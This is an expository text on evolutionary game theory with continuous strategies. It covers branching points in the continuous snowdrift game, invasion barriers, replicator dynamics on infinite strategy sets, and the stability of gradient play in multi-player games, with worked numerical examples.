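The gradient is (4b₂ − 2c₂)x + b₁ − c₁, so there is at most one singular point,

x* = (c₁ − b₁)/(4b₂ − 2c₂).

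There π₁₁ = 2(b₂ − c₂) and π₁₂ = 2b₂. The point is a strict equilibrium if b₂ < c₂ and convergence stable if 2b₂ < c₂. With benefits that level off as investment grows (b₂ < 0), it is therefore a branching point if

2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0.

For branching to occur, costs must also level off, more sharply than benefits but less than twice as sharply. Sasaki and Okada (2015) point out in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* that branching cannot occur when costs rise at an increasing rate.

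Hauert simulated the game with three sets of parameters that all put the singular point at 0.6:

| b₂, b₁, c₂, c₁ | π₁₁ | π₁₁ + π₁₂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, 7, −1, 4.6 | −1 | −4 | Investment goes to 0.6 and stays there |
| −1.4, 6, −1.6, 4.56 | 0.4 | −2.4 | Investment goes to 0.6, then the population splits |
| −0.5, 3.4, −1.5, 4 | 2 | 1 | Investment falls to 0 from below 0.6 and rises to 1 from above it |

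There is no singular point to classify if c₁ in the first row is 8 or 2 instead of 4.6. At 8, the gradient is negative everywhere and investment disappears. At 2, the gradient is positive everywhere and everyone ends up investing the maximum.

In the branching case in the second row, each player earns 3.024 when everyone invests 0.6. A mutant that invests nothing earns 3.096, and one that invests 1 earns 3.056. The first units of investment cost the most, so a mutant does better by either avoiding that cost entirely or investing more than 0.6. The two types then diverge until one invests nothing and the other invests 1, with about 59% of the population in the second group. Average investment hardly changes, but average payoff falls to 2.69.

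Hauert calls this the "Tragedy of the Commune", because selection can favour very unequal contributions to a common good. Before the population splits, its average payoff is also below the maximum. If everyone invested 0.93, each would earn 3.46.

The reverse can also happen, with two types merging into one. Many models of cooperation start with full cooperators and complete cheaters, who coexist in the ordinary snowdrift game. Sasaki and Okada studied what happens when such a population can evolve intermediate levels of investment. If b₂ < c₂, the two types evolve towards each other until they meet at x*. One may die out on the way, but the other still reaches x*. With the parameters in the first row of the table, the mixture of extremes earns 3.48 on average, a mutant investing 0.5 earns 3.61, and a population at 0.6 earns 3.84. For some parameters, however, Sasaki and Okada found that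 merging lowered cooperation or payoff.

Second derivatives at x* also can't show how far the branches will go. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial on evolutionary games, includes a version with benefits proportional to 1 − e^(−s) and logarithmic costs, where the upper branch stops at an investment of about 2.1 instead of rising to the maximum. Another version, with square-root benefits, has both a branching point and a repelling point. Populations that start below the repelling point fall to the branching point and split, while those that start above it rise to the maximum without splitting.

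Branching can also occur when the payoff has no simple formula. In the snowdrift game studied by Couto and colleagues, evolution levels off at a sensitivity to payoffs of 5.58, where neither more sensitive nor less sensitive mutants can invade. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to choose a risky joint action, the population approaches a sensitivity of 3.01. Both kinds of mutant can then invade, and the population splits into one group of learners that becomes more sensitive and another that becomes less so.

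### The tests as invasion barriers

The three tests have a common interpretation in terms of the invasion barrier. Recall that when mutants a small distance u from x* make up a share ε of the population, their advantage is approximately

u²(½π₁₁ + επ₁₂).

At ε = 0 the bracket is ½π₁₁, the quantity in the equilibrium test. At ε = ½ it is half of π₁₁ + π₁₂, the quantity in the convergence test, and at ε = 1 it is the quantity in the NIS test. A strict equilibrium therefore has a barrier above zero, and a CSS has a barrier above one half. At a strict equilibrium that is also an NIS, mutants do worse at every share.

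The bracket is linear in ε, so it cannot be negative at both ends and positive in the middle, or the reverse. This again rules out two of the eight combinations.

One half matters because when mutants and residents are equally common, the population's average strategy is halfway between theirs. Which group does better then depends on the gradient at that midpoint. If x* is convergence stable, the gradient points towards x*, so the individuals playing x* do better.

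The barriers found earlier for a = −1 fit this pattern. Mutants never do better than residents when b = 0.5, and the barrier is two thirds when b = 1.5 and one third when b = 3. For a = 1, mutants do better at every share when b = 1, but only below two thirds of the population when b = −1.5 and below one third when b = −3.

A theorem by Cressman and Apaloo extends this to several kinds of mutant at once. Borderline cases aside, x* is a CSS exactly when it earns more than the population average whenever at least half the population uses it, whatever mixture of nearby strategies the rest use. It is both a strict equilibrium and an NIS exactly when it earns more than the average however few use it. This difference matters in populations with many strategies.

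A very low barrier may give little protection in a finite population. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, proved that for any population size there are snowdrift games in which a lone mutant does worse than the residents, yet selection favours its eventual takeover, even when mutations are arbitrarily small. Here, selection favours a takeover if a mutant's chance of replacing everyone exceeds that of a mutation with no effect. When the game is between pairs, Molina and Earn's condition means that one mutant does worse than the residents but two do better, so the mutants gain the advantage once chance produces a second one. They also found a condition under which the usual test is reliable for a given game in sufficiently large populations, but no general rule for how large the population must be.

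### Why the differences vanish for mixed strategies

The ESS was first developed for matrix games, which have a few actions and in which a strategy can be the probability of choosing one of them. A player's expected payoff in these games is linear in its own probability, so π₁₁ is zero and the three concepts coincide.

Take the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth 10. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, two Doves share, and two Hawks fight, which costs them 20 in total, so that each averages −5. If x is an animal's probability of playing Hawk and y is its opponent's, then

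π₁ = 5 − 10y.

The gradient is zero at y = ½, where π₁₁ = 0 and π₁₂ = −10. Against opponents that play Hawk half the time, every strategy earns 2.5, so every mutant ties with the residents. The tie-breaking part of the ESS definition then requires residents to do better than mutants against a mutant. Residents meet this condition; against a pure Hawk, for example, a resident averages −2.5 and another pure Hawk averages −5.

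That tie-breaking condition, π(y, y) < π(x*, y), is also the definition of an NIS. In the barrier calculation, the bracket ½π₁₁ + επ₁₂ reduces to επ₁₂, which has the same sign at every mutant share above zero. If π₁₂ is negative, mutants do worse than residents as soon as they can meet each other, the population returns to x* after small shifts, and x* can invade its neighbours. Cressman and Apaloo therefore describe the CSS and the NIS as two different generalisations of the matrix-game ESS. The two differ only when the payoff is nonlinear in an individual's own strategy.

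With π₁₁ = 0, coexisting types have no tendency to diverge or merge. A population of animals that all play Hawk half the time has the same average behaviour as one with equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves, and payoffs alone favour neither. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, examined how chance determines which of the two a finite population reaches. By their formula, if pure Hawks, pure Doves and animals that mix the two equally start in equal numbers, the mixing type takes over about half the time and otherwise disappears, leaving Hawks and Doves. The odds stay essentially the same however large the population is, although an earlier argument had predicted that the mixing type would almost always win in large populations.

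### Common errors

- Reading a zero gradient as an equilibrium. In the snowdrift game with branching, mutants at 0.5 or 0.7 earn only 0.002 more than residents at 0.6. A population can therefore linger there for a long time, and a simulation that ends too early will make the point look stable.
- Stopping after one test. The engineer Thomas Vincent and the biologist Joel Brown promoted a "maximum principle", by which no mutant may have a positive growth rate at a stable outcome. Cressman and Apaloo note that 0 meets this requirement in the running example when a < 0 and 2a + b > 0, even though populations move away from it. They suggest calling points that meet it "candidate" stable outcomes.
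- Ignoring distant mutants. All three tests are local, so 0 passes them with the earlier payoff −x² + x⁴, although a mutant at 1.5 can invade.
- Mixing up the two curvatures. For a payoff of the form B(x + y) − C(x), resistance to nearby mutants requires B″(2x*) − C″(x*) < 0, while convergence requires 2B″(2x*) − C″(x*) < 0. The factor of 2 appears only when residents and mutant move together. Hauert's chapter also prints it in the general condition for resistance to mutants, where it does not belong, although the chapter's condition for quadratic functions is correct.
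- Treating a zero second derivative as a pass or a fail. In the Hawk-Dove game π₁₁ is zero and the point is stable in every sense. With the payoff −x⁴ + 4xy, π₁₁ is also zero at 0 and no rare mutant can invade, but the gradient is 4x − 4x³, so a population slightly above 0 moves up to 1.

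## Populations that contain many strategies at once

The tests so far compare a nearly uniform population with one type of mutant. Many populations contain a range of strategies at once, and a strategy that beats each rival separately can lose to two of them together. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, cite an example with the payoff

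π(x, y) = (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴.

Among residents at 0, a mutant at x earns −x⁴ and the residents earn 0. Among residents at x, a mutant at 0 earns x⁴ and the residents earn −2x⁴. So 0 is a strict equilibrium and can also invade any neighbour. But suppose a population at 0 contains equal numbers of mutants at x and −x. Two mutants of opposite types each earn 14x⁴ when they meet. If the mutants make up more than a sixth of the population, they earn more than the residents, however close x is to 0.

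### An equation for the whole distribution

Let P describe how strategies are distributed in a population, so that P(A) is the share of members whose strategy lies in a set A, such as the numbers between 0.1 and 0.2. Let π(x, P) be the average payoff of strategy x against a random member, and π(P, P) the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation is then

dP(A)/dt = ∫_A [π(x, P) − π(P, P)] P(dx).

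The integral applies the earlier rule to every strategy in A and adds up the changes.

In the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy, only two features of the population matter for payoffs: the mean m and the variance V of its strategies. Strategy x earns ax² + bxm, and the population average is aV + (a + b)m². Strategy 0 earns nothing, so its lead over the average is

−aV − (a + b)m².

With a = −1 and b = 1.5, this is V − m²/2. Strategy 0 therefore becomes more common when the population is widely spread compared with its distance from 0, and less common when the population is tightly clustered away from 0.

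Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces*, proved that the replicator equation has exactly one solution from any starting distribution if payoffs are bounded, even if they are discontinuous. The equation contains no mutation, so a strategy absent at the start never appears, and one present at the start never disappears completely, though it can become extremely rare.

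### What holds for finitely many strategies

A population state is a rest point if the replicator equation leaves it unchanged. It is stable if populations that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. With finitely many strategies, three results connect these properties to the static tests:

- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If some strategy earned more than the residents, a few individuals using it would multiply and carry the population away.
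- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- Every ESS is asymptotically stable, but not every asymptotically stable state is an ESS.

The last two results rely on a uniform invasion barrier. Every ESS has one when there are finitely many strategies, but an ESS on a continuum of strategies may not.

### A strict equilibrium that gives way

Oechssler and Riedel showed that this can make a strict equilibrium unstable, using the payoff −x⁴ + 4xy on the interval from −1 to 1. As the section on invasion explained, 0 is a strict equilibrium here, but mutants at x need only a share of x²/4 to do better than the residents. If η is the mutants' share, the replicator equation gives

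dη/dt = η(1 − η)x²(4η − x²).

Suppose 1% of the population switches from 0 to 0.1. This exceeds the barrier of 0.25%, so their share grows. It takes about 2,950 units of time to reach one half, but only 140 more to reach 99%. A smaller initial group can also take over if it switches to a strategy closer to 0, so limiting the group's size, however strictly, does not keep the population near its starting state. The payoff function is smooth and the interval is bounded, so the failure does not come from jumps in payoff or an unbounded range of strategies.

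If the players can choose only from a finite grid of numbers, 0 is asymptotically stable again. But the largest group it can withstand falls from 0.25% of the population with a grid spacing of 0.1 to 0.0025% with a spacing of 0.01. Oechssler and Riedel conclude that the example casts doubt on the finite test, which does not distinguish robust equilibria from those for which this maximum group size shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer.

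Their remedy is to require uninvadability, a uniform barrier that also holds against groups of mutants using several strategies. If x* is uninvadable and nearly everyone uses it, nearly everyone will continue to use it. Whenever the mutants' total share is below the barrier, x* earns more than the average, so the share using x* keeps rising. Because that share cannot exceed one, the payoff advantage of x* over the average must shrink to zero. If payoffs are also continuous, the advantage can vanish only if the rest of the population concentrates ever closer to x*.

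The Cournot market shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose a large population of firms meets in random pairs, with outputs between 0 and 6. A firm producing 4 then earns

2(m − 4)² + V

more than the average firm. This is positive for every population except one in which all firms produce 4. By Oechssler and Riedel's result for games of this type, the population converges to 4 from any starting distribution in which some share of firms, however small, already produces 4.

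A game about harvesting gives the opposite result. Two gatherers each decide when to pick a growing mushroom, and whoever comes first takes it. As in the price war described earlier, each wants to arrive slightly before the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to come at time 0, when the mushroom is worth nothing. Gatherers who wait longer earn something when they meet each other and lose nothing when they meet someone who comes at time 0, so any group of them can invade. If gatherers can come only at whole minutes, the population settles on minute 1. In continuous time there is no first moment after 0, and Oechssler and Riedel left open where the population goes. If the gatherers need some minimum time to react, the earliest possible time is uninvadable and attracts the population.

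### What counts as a small disturbance

Stability means recovery from small disturbances, so it depends on which disturbances count as small. With finitely many strategies, the same disturbances are small under all the usual measures of distance between populations, but this isn't true when the strategies form an interval.

One way to measure how close two populations are, called the strong topology, is to compare the share of each population that uses each set of strategies. If 1% of a population switches strategies, the old and new populations are close, however far those individuals move. If everyone moves from 0 to 0.001, the two populations are as far apart as possible, just as if everyone had moved to 10.

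Another measure, the weak topology, also accounts for the distance between strategies. *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Oechssler and Riedel, 2005) describes it with a population in which a share ε moves from strategy u to strategy x. The distance between the populations before and after the move is the smaller of ε and |x − u|, so a disturbance is small if only a few individuals change a lot or if everyone changes slightly.

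In the running example, with a = −1 and b = 3, a population playing 0 is stable by the strong measure but unstable by the weak one. Members who play 0 earn V − 2m² more than the average. If fewer than a third of the members leave 0, this difference is positive whatever strategies they switch to. But if the whole population spreads evenly between 0 and 0.1, V is about 0.0008 and 2m² is 0.005, so members who play 0 earn less than the average. The mean then rises until nearly everyone plays 0.1, the highest strategy present.

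Oechssler and Riedel defended the strong measure in 2001, arguing that every member must mutate to turn one uniform population into another, which would be very rare. With Hofbauer, they later preferred the weak measure, partly because an observer can know a starting population only approximately. The weak measure seems better for most applications. Nobody who measures animals' body sizes can distinguish a population at exactly 0 from one at 0.001, and small errors in copying a strategy can affect everyone at once.

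The weak measure also creates a difficulty, because it allows a few individuals to be very far away. *Dynamic Stability of the Replicator Equation with Continuous Strategy Space* (Cressman, 2004) discusses the payoff −x² + x²y². Strategy 0 beats every alternative near 0, but a group at a distant x outgrows it once the group's share of the population exceeds 1/x², which is 1% at x = 10 and 0.01% at x = 100. Cressman therefore considers only starting populations whose members all lie close to the candidate. Since the replicator equation adds no strategies, the members stay close, and the remaining question is whether the population converges to the candidate.

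Whether a strategy is stable also depends on the rule by which individuals change strategies. Hofbauer and colleagues studied the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which individuals can take up any strategy that would earn more than the average, even if nobody uses it yet. For b = 3, the strategy 0 is unstable under this rule by the strong measure too, because individuals leave it for better strategies nearby. For any b between 0 and 2, the population converges to 0 in the weak sense, though the share at exactly 0 can fall. In a simulation with the payoff −x² − 2xy, half the population began at 0 and half at 0.8. After a few steps, most members had left both points and were spread between −0.4 and 0.4. They later gathered around 0.

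### Why a continuously stable strategy needs intermediate strategies

With a = −1 and b = 1.5, the strategy 0 is continuously stable, so a uniform population that changes in small steps returns to it. Now let a population contain only 0 and 0.1, with a share p at 0.1. Under the replicator equation,

dp/dt = 0.01p(1 − p)(1.5p − 1).

If p starts at 60%, it falls to zero, but if it starts at 90%, it rises until almost everyone is at 0.1. The dividing line is two thirds, the invasion barrier found earlier, and it stays the same if 0.1 is replaced with 0.001. So some populations that start arbitrarily close to 0 do not return to 0.

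These populations fail to return because they lack the intermediate strategies through which a uniform population approaches 0. A population returns regardless of which other strategies are present only if 0 is also a neighbourhood invader, as it is with b = 0.5. Strategy 0 then earns V + m²/2 more than the population average, and this difference is always positive. Cressman proved that, when second derivatives settle both tests, a strict equilibrium that is also a neighbourhood invader attracts every population whose members are all close to it, provided some share of them already uses it.

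A continuously stable strategy attracts fewer populations. For quadratic payoffs, however, Cressman and Hofbauer (2005) proved in *Measure dynamics on a one-dimensional continuous trait space* that it attracts every population spread over an interval containing it. The population may be very thin in parts of the interval but must leave no gaps.

Their argument repeatedly eliminates strategies that do worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. Take the interval from −1 to 1, with a = −1 and b = 1.5. Against an opponent at y, strategy 0.75 earns

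0.4375 − 0.375y

more than strategy 1. Since y is at most 1, this lead is at least 0.0625. In the same way, 0.75 beats every strategy above it, and −0.75 beats every strategy below it, so the population outside these limits dwindles. Once nearly all opponents lie between −0.75 and 0.75, the same reasoning rules out strategies beyond ±0.56, then ±0.42, and so on. After ten rounds the limits are ±0.056. Each round multiplies them by 0.75, the slope of the best-response line, so the argument works whenever b lies between −2 and 2. For lower values of b, 0 is a neighbourhood invader and the population converges for that reason.

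A simulation on a grid of strategies can miss this result. With strategies 0.01 apart, a population at 0.01 earns 0.00005 per member, while mutants at 0 earn 0 and mutants at 0.02 earn −0.0001. The population stays at 0.01 because only strategies between 0.005 and 0.01 could invade, and the grid contains none of them. A finer grid brings the stopping point closer to 0.

Convergence can also be much slower than the canonical equation predicts. Cressman and colleagues showed that a population whose strategies follow a normal distribution keeps that shape when payoffs are quadratic. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, its variance and mean are

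V(t) = V₀/(1 + 2V₀t) and m(t) = m₀(1 + 2V₀t)^(−1/4).

Suppose the mean starts at 4 and the variance at 1. If the variance stayed at 1, the mean would reach 2 after 1.4 units of time and 0.4 after 4.6. Under the replicator equation it takes 7.5 units to reach 2 and about 5,000 to reach 0.4, because selection reduces the variance and the mean moves more slowly as the variance shrinks. When the mean reaches 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.01, so 0 lies 40 standard deviations away. The equation still has some members near 0 because it assumes an infinite population. A finite population would have none left there, and further progress would depend on new mutations.

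Louge (2010), in *On the Stability of CSS under the Replicator Dynamic*, extended the elimination argument beyond quadratic payoffs. Louge assumed that each player's payoff has a single peak in its own strategy. If best responses also rise with the opponent's strategy, every continuously stable strategy attracts populations spread over a small interval around it. If best responses may fall, Louge required the best response to any nearby strategy x to be closer to the equilibrium than x is. Without that condition, convergence can fail even when the population covers the interval without gaps.

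In an economic example, two bidders in an auction have private values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Under strategy x, a bidder with value v bids v^x/2. At the equilibrium, x = 1, both bid half their value. The best-response curve has a slope of 0.75 there, as in the running example with b = 1.5, so x = 1 is continuously stable but not a neighbourhood invader. If everyone uses 1.1, the best response is about 1.07, and a bidder who switches straight to 1 does worse than the rest. Louge showed that a population spread over any interval of exponents containing 1, even a wide one, still converges to 1.

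### Splitting into two groups

With a = 1 and b = −3, the strategy 0 is a branching point. Let strategies range from −1 to 1. In a population with mean m, an individual at x earns x² − 3mx. Compare this with a randomiser that plays 1 with probability (1 + x)/2 and −1 otherwise, so that its average strategy is also x. It earns

1 − 3mx,

which is more by 1 − x², whatever the rest of the population does. Every strategy between the two ends therefore loses ground to the ends taken together, and in the long run almost everyone is at −1 or 1. An individual at 1 then earns 6m less than one at −1, so whichever group is larger shrinks. The process ends with half the population at each extreme.

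A population that starts evenly spread over the whole interval keeps a mean of 0 but never gathers there. Strategy x earns x², so members near the ends multiply fastest from the start. After 10 units of time, the population is about 22,000 times as dense at the ends as in the middle.

A tightly clustered population comes closer to the account in the previous section. Suppose its strategies form a bell-shaped hump around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 37.5 units of time, the hump has moved to about 0.25 and its standard deviation has doubled. By time 50 the hump has disappeared, and the population then builds up at the two ends. The population starts to widen before it reaches 0, whereas the canonical equation describes a single strategy that reaches 0 before splitting.

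If the starting population does not reach the ends of the interval, the groups form at the outermost strategies present. A population initially spread between −0.2 and 0.5 ends with 57% at −0.2 and 43% at 0.5. Later mutations would move the groups further apart, as in the previous section.

Cressman and Hofbauer showed in general that the population converges to two strategies in the branching cases. Geritz et al. found that, with several traits, a population with little initial variation around a branching point also evolves towards two types, however many it starts with. Their result holds as long as the quadratic approximation is accurate and the population does not fall back to a single type.

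### Stable mixtures and other rules of change

The final state in this example is a mixture, so the result on uninvadable single strategies does not cover it. Hingu, Rao and Shaiju (2016), in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games*, proved that a mixture P of finitely many strategies is asymptotically stable under the strong measure if it is strongly uninvadable. This means that, against every other population R close enough to P, members of P would earn more on average than members of R do. For the equal mixture of −1 and 1, the difference is

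1 − V − m² + 3m²,

where m and V describe R. Since V + m² is the average of x² in R, it cannot exceed 1. The difference is therefore positive unless everyone in R is at an end and the mean is 0, in which case R is the mixture itself. The mixture thus recovers whenever a small share of the population changes strategy, whatever they change to.

Van Veelen and Spreij had already shown that only mixtures of finitely many strategies can be asymptotically stable against all such disturbances. When a mixture contains infinitely many strategies, a small disturbance can eliminate every strategy in a narrow band, and the replicator equation cannot bring them back.

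The war of attrition has an equilibrium in which the population contains many different waiting times. Oechssler and Riedel considered a version with a longest possible waiting time. With a prize of 10 and a limit of 20, waiting times follow the usual exponential distribution up to 15, nobody gives up between 15 and 20, and 22% of the population waits until the limit. They proved that the population converges weakly to this distribution as long as every waiting time in the equilibrium is sufficiently represented at the start.

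Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, sought conditions for convergence that would cover many rules of change at once. They assumed that the strategy set is closed and bounded and that payoffs are continuous. Using a method from control engineering, they treated the population as a system that stores energy and the game as the source of that energy. If the energy supplied by the game never increases the population's stored energy, and some technical conditions hold, the population converges in the weak sense to Nash equilibria.

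These requirements are easiest to check for monotone games. For any two populations P and Q, such a game satisfies

π(P, P) + π(Q, Q) − π(P, Q) − π(Q, P) ≤ 0,

which roughly means that strategies become less rewarding as more individuals adopt them. In the running example, the left side equals b times the squared difference between the two populations' means, so the game is monotone when b is zero or negative. The theorem then covers the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics and rules under which individuals compare their own strategy with an alternative and switch if it pays more. With a = 1 and b = −3, both kinds of rule therefore lead to half the population at each extreme, which is the population's only Nash equilibrium. With a = −1 and b = 1.5 the game is not monotone, although Hofbauer and colleagues proved convergence to 0 for one of these rules, so monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary.

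Convergence can also depend on whether payoffs are continuous. Anderson and colleagues found that versions of the war of attrition with finitely many waiting times meet the conditions for convergence under the earlier theory for finite games, but the version with a continuum of waiting times fails to converge. They traced the failure to the conditions that this version violates, and constructed a variant with continuous payoffs that does converge.

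## When each player follows its own gradient

Unlike the members of one population, separate players may have different payoff functions. Write u₁(x₁, x₂) for player 1's payoff and u₂(x₁, x₂) for player 2's. In gradient play, each player moves its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the other's number were fixed:

dx₁/dt = ∂u₁/∂x₁ and dx₂/dt = ∂u₂/∂x₂.

These equations describe the limit of very small steps.

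In the Cournot market from the earlier sections, firm 1's gradient is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ and firm 2's is 12 − q₁ − 2q₂. Both are zero when each firm produces 4. Whether the firms return to 4 after a disturbance depends on how the gradients change near that point, which the game Jacobian records:

J = [[∂²u₁/∂x₁², ∂²u₁/∂x₁∂x₂], [∂²u₂/∂x₂∂x₁, ∂²u₂/∂x₂²]].

The first row describes player 1's gradient, and the second describes player 2's. The diagonal entries, J₁₁ and J₂₂, are the curvatures of each player's payoff in its own number. The off-diagonal entries, J₁₂ and J₂₁, measure how much one player's move changes the other's incentive.

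For the two firms, J = [[−2, −1], [−1, −2]]. If both firms produce h too much, both gradients are −3h, so the shared excess shrinks at rate 3. If one produces h too much and the other h too little, the gradients are −h and +h, so the gap shrinks at rate 1. The eigenvalues of J are therefore −3 and −1. Every disturbance is a combination of these two patterns, so both firms' outputs return to 4.

In general, a point where all gradients are zero attracts nearby players if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, and players leave it in some direction if any eigenvalue has a positive one. Complex eigenvalues mean that the players circle the point as they approach or leave it. For two players with one number each, both real parts are negative exactly when

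J₁₁ + J₂₂ < 0 and J₁₁J₂₂ − J₁₂J₂₁ > 0.

The first quantity is the trace of J and the second is its determinant. The local Nash test requires only that J₁₁ and J₂₂ are both negative. It does not use the other two entries, so a point can pass either test and fail the other.

### Why this is not hill-climbing

If both players had the same payoff function, every small step would raise their shared payoff, so they could never return to a point they had left. J would also be symmetric, because the mixed second derivative of a smooth function doesn't depend on the order of differentiation.

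In most games, J₁₂ comes from one player's payoff function and J₂₁ from the other's, so they need not be equal, and there may be no single function whose gradient both players follow. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) attributes the unusual behaviour of gradient play to this asymmetry.

Suppose u₁ = x₁x₂ and u₂ = −x₁x₂. Player 1's gradient is x₂ and player 2's is −x₁. Players who start at (1, 0) move to (0, −1), then to (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and return to (1, 0) after 6.3 units of time. Each player always moves in the direction that raises its own payoff, yet together they circle the origin forever. The eigenvalues are i and −i, whose real parts are zero. If the players take steps of 0.1 times the gradient instead of moving continuously, they overshoot slightly each time, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from the origin than when they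 started.

More complicated motion is also possible. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, is gradient play in a two-player game, and that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is gradient play in a three-player game. Such games are easy to construct. To make a player's number move at a chosen speed that depends on everyone's position, let its payoff be the integral of that speed over its own number. For the oscillator, one choice is

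u₁ = ½x₁² − x₁⁴/12 − x₁x₂ and u₂ = x₁x₂.

From any starting point except (0, 0), the players end up on the same loop, where x₁ goes from about −2 to 2 and back every 6.7 units of time.

### An equilibrium that players leave

Let u₁ = −½x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and u₂ = −½x₂² + 2x₁x₂, so that

J = [[−1, 2], [2, −1]].

If one player stays at 0, the other earns −½x² by moving to x, so both playing 0 is a strict Nash equilibrium. But the Jacobian of the gradient dynamics has determinant 1 − 4 = −3 and eigenvalues 1 and −3, so the equilibrium is unstable. If both players shift up by 0.1, each has a gradient of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so both move further up. If one shifts up and the other down by the same amount, they return to 0.

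A point that attracts in one direction and repels in another, like this one, is a saddle. Players can approach it before moving away. If they start at 0.1 and −0.09, they are at about 0.018 and 0.009 after 1 unit of time, but after 5 units both are at 0.74.

This game does have a single landscape, with height −½x₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₁x₂. From (0, 0), the height falls along both axes but rises in both directions along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The Nash condition covers only movement along the axes, because a player acting alone can change only its own strategy. Both players also gain by leaving the equilibrium along the diagonal, since each earns 1.5x² when both play x.

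### An attractor that is not an equilibrium

Now take a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

u₁ = ½x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + x₂² and u₂ = −u₁.

Its Jacobian is

J = [[1, −3], [3, −2]].

If player 1 alone moves from (0, 0) to any other x₁, it earns ½x₁² more, so (0, 0) minimizes its payoff and is not even a local Nash equilibrium. But the Jacobian of the gradient dynamics there has trace −1 and determinant −2 + 9 = 7, so gradient play converges to (0, 0) from nearby points.

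If player 1 is at 0.1 and player 2 is at 0, player 1's gradient is +0.1, so player 1 starts to move away from 0. Player 2's gradient is +0.3, so player 2 moves in the same direction faster. Once x₂ is more than a third of x₁, player 1's gradient turns negative and player 1 moves back towards 0. The players spiral in towards (0, 0), and each full turn takes about 2.4 units of time and reduces their distance from it by about 70%. In a real process with finite steps, they would converge to (0, 0) only if each step were less than a seventh of the gradient.

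Now let player 1 move four times as fast. This multiplies the first row by four:

[[4, −12], [3, −2]].

The trace is now +2, so the players spiral outwards. Player 2 no longer follows quickly enough to turn player 1 back. The point attracts only if player 1 moves less than twice as fast as player 2.

Mazumdar and colleagues consider such attractors undesirable and of doubtful relevance to the game, because a player would leave if it considered a deviation directly instead of following its gradient. But this one is meaningful if player 1 moves first and expects player 2 to respond. Player 2's best response to x₁ is 1.5x₁, which gives player 1 a payoff of −1.75x₁², so player 1 does best by choosing 0. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that such strict leader–follower equilibria attract gradient play in zero-sum games if the follower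 moves sufficiently faster than the leader. It also gives an example of such an equilibrium that does not attract gradient play at some speed ratios.

### One population or two players

Suppose two players have the same payoff function, π(x₁, x₂) for the first and π(x₂, x₁) for the second, and both are at a singular point x*. Then

J = [[π₁₁, π₁₂], [π₁₂, π₁₁]].

If both shift up by h, each gradient changes by (π₁₁ + π₁₂)h. If player 1 shifts up by h and player 2 down by h, player 1's gradient changes by (π₁₁ − π₁₂)h and player 2's by the opposite amount. The eigenvalues are therefore

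π₁₁ + π₁₂ and π₁₁ − π₁₂.

The first eigenvalue is the quantity in the convergence test for a single population. The second eigenvalue describes the players' strategies moving apart, which cannot happen in a uniform population. In the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy, the eigenvalues are 2a + b and 2a − b.

| a, b | 2a + b (moving together) | 2a − b (moving apart) | Uniform population | Two players |
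|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Returns to 0 | Return to 0 |
| −1, 3 | 1 | −5 | Leaves 0 | Leave 0 in the same direction |
| −1, −3 | −5 | 1 | Returns to 0 | Leave 0 in opposite directions |
| 1, −3 | −1 | 5 | Moves to 0, where it can split | Leave 0 in opposite directions |

With a = −1 and b = −3, two players who start at 4 and 3.9 at first behave much like a population. After 1 unit of time they are at about 0.16 and −0.11. But the gap between them keeps growing, and after 5.3 units they reach 10 and −10. Players end at 0 only if they start at exactly the same number and never deviate from each other.

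The slope of the best-response curve gives the same result. A uniform population returns to a strict equilibrium if the slope there is below 1. Two identical players return only if the slope is also above −1, because otherwise each responds to the other's shift by moving even further in the opposite direction. The slope is −1.5 when a = −1 and b = −3, but −0.5 in the Cournot market.

The last row of the table shows another difference. Small mutations can lead a population to a fitness minimum, but two identical players can never be attracted to a shared payoff minimum. If π₁₁ is positive, the two eigenvalues have a positive sum, so at least one is positive.

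In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, playing Hawk half the time is stable in a single population. With two separate players, J is [[0, −10], [−10, 0]], which has eigenvalues of −10 and 10, so the same mix is unstable. If player 1 plays Hawk slightly more than half the time, player 2 does better by playing Hawk less often, which makes Hawk even better for player 1. Eventually one player always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove.

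When players choose probabilities over a few actions, each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the diagonal of J is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) concludes that a mixed equilibrium can be stable only if all the eigenvalues of J there are purely imaginary. To first order, the players then circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

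### Which equilibria players almost surely avoid

Players converge to the equilibrium with J = [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] only if they start exactly on the line x₁ = −x₂. A randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of lying on that line, however close it is to the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the same holds for saddles in general if the players' gradients change at a bounded rate and their steps are small enough. The starting points from which players converge to a saddle then have zero total area, or zero volume when the players choose more than two numbers in total. The result also holds when players measure their gradients with random errors, provided the errors push in every direction and the steps shrink suitably over time.

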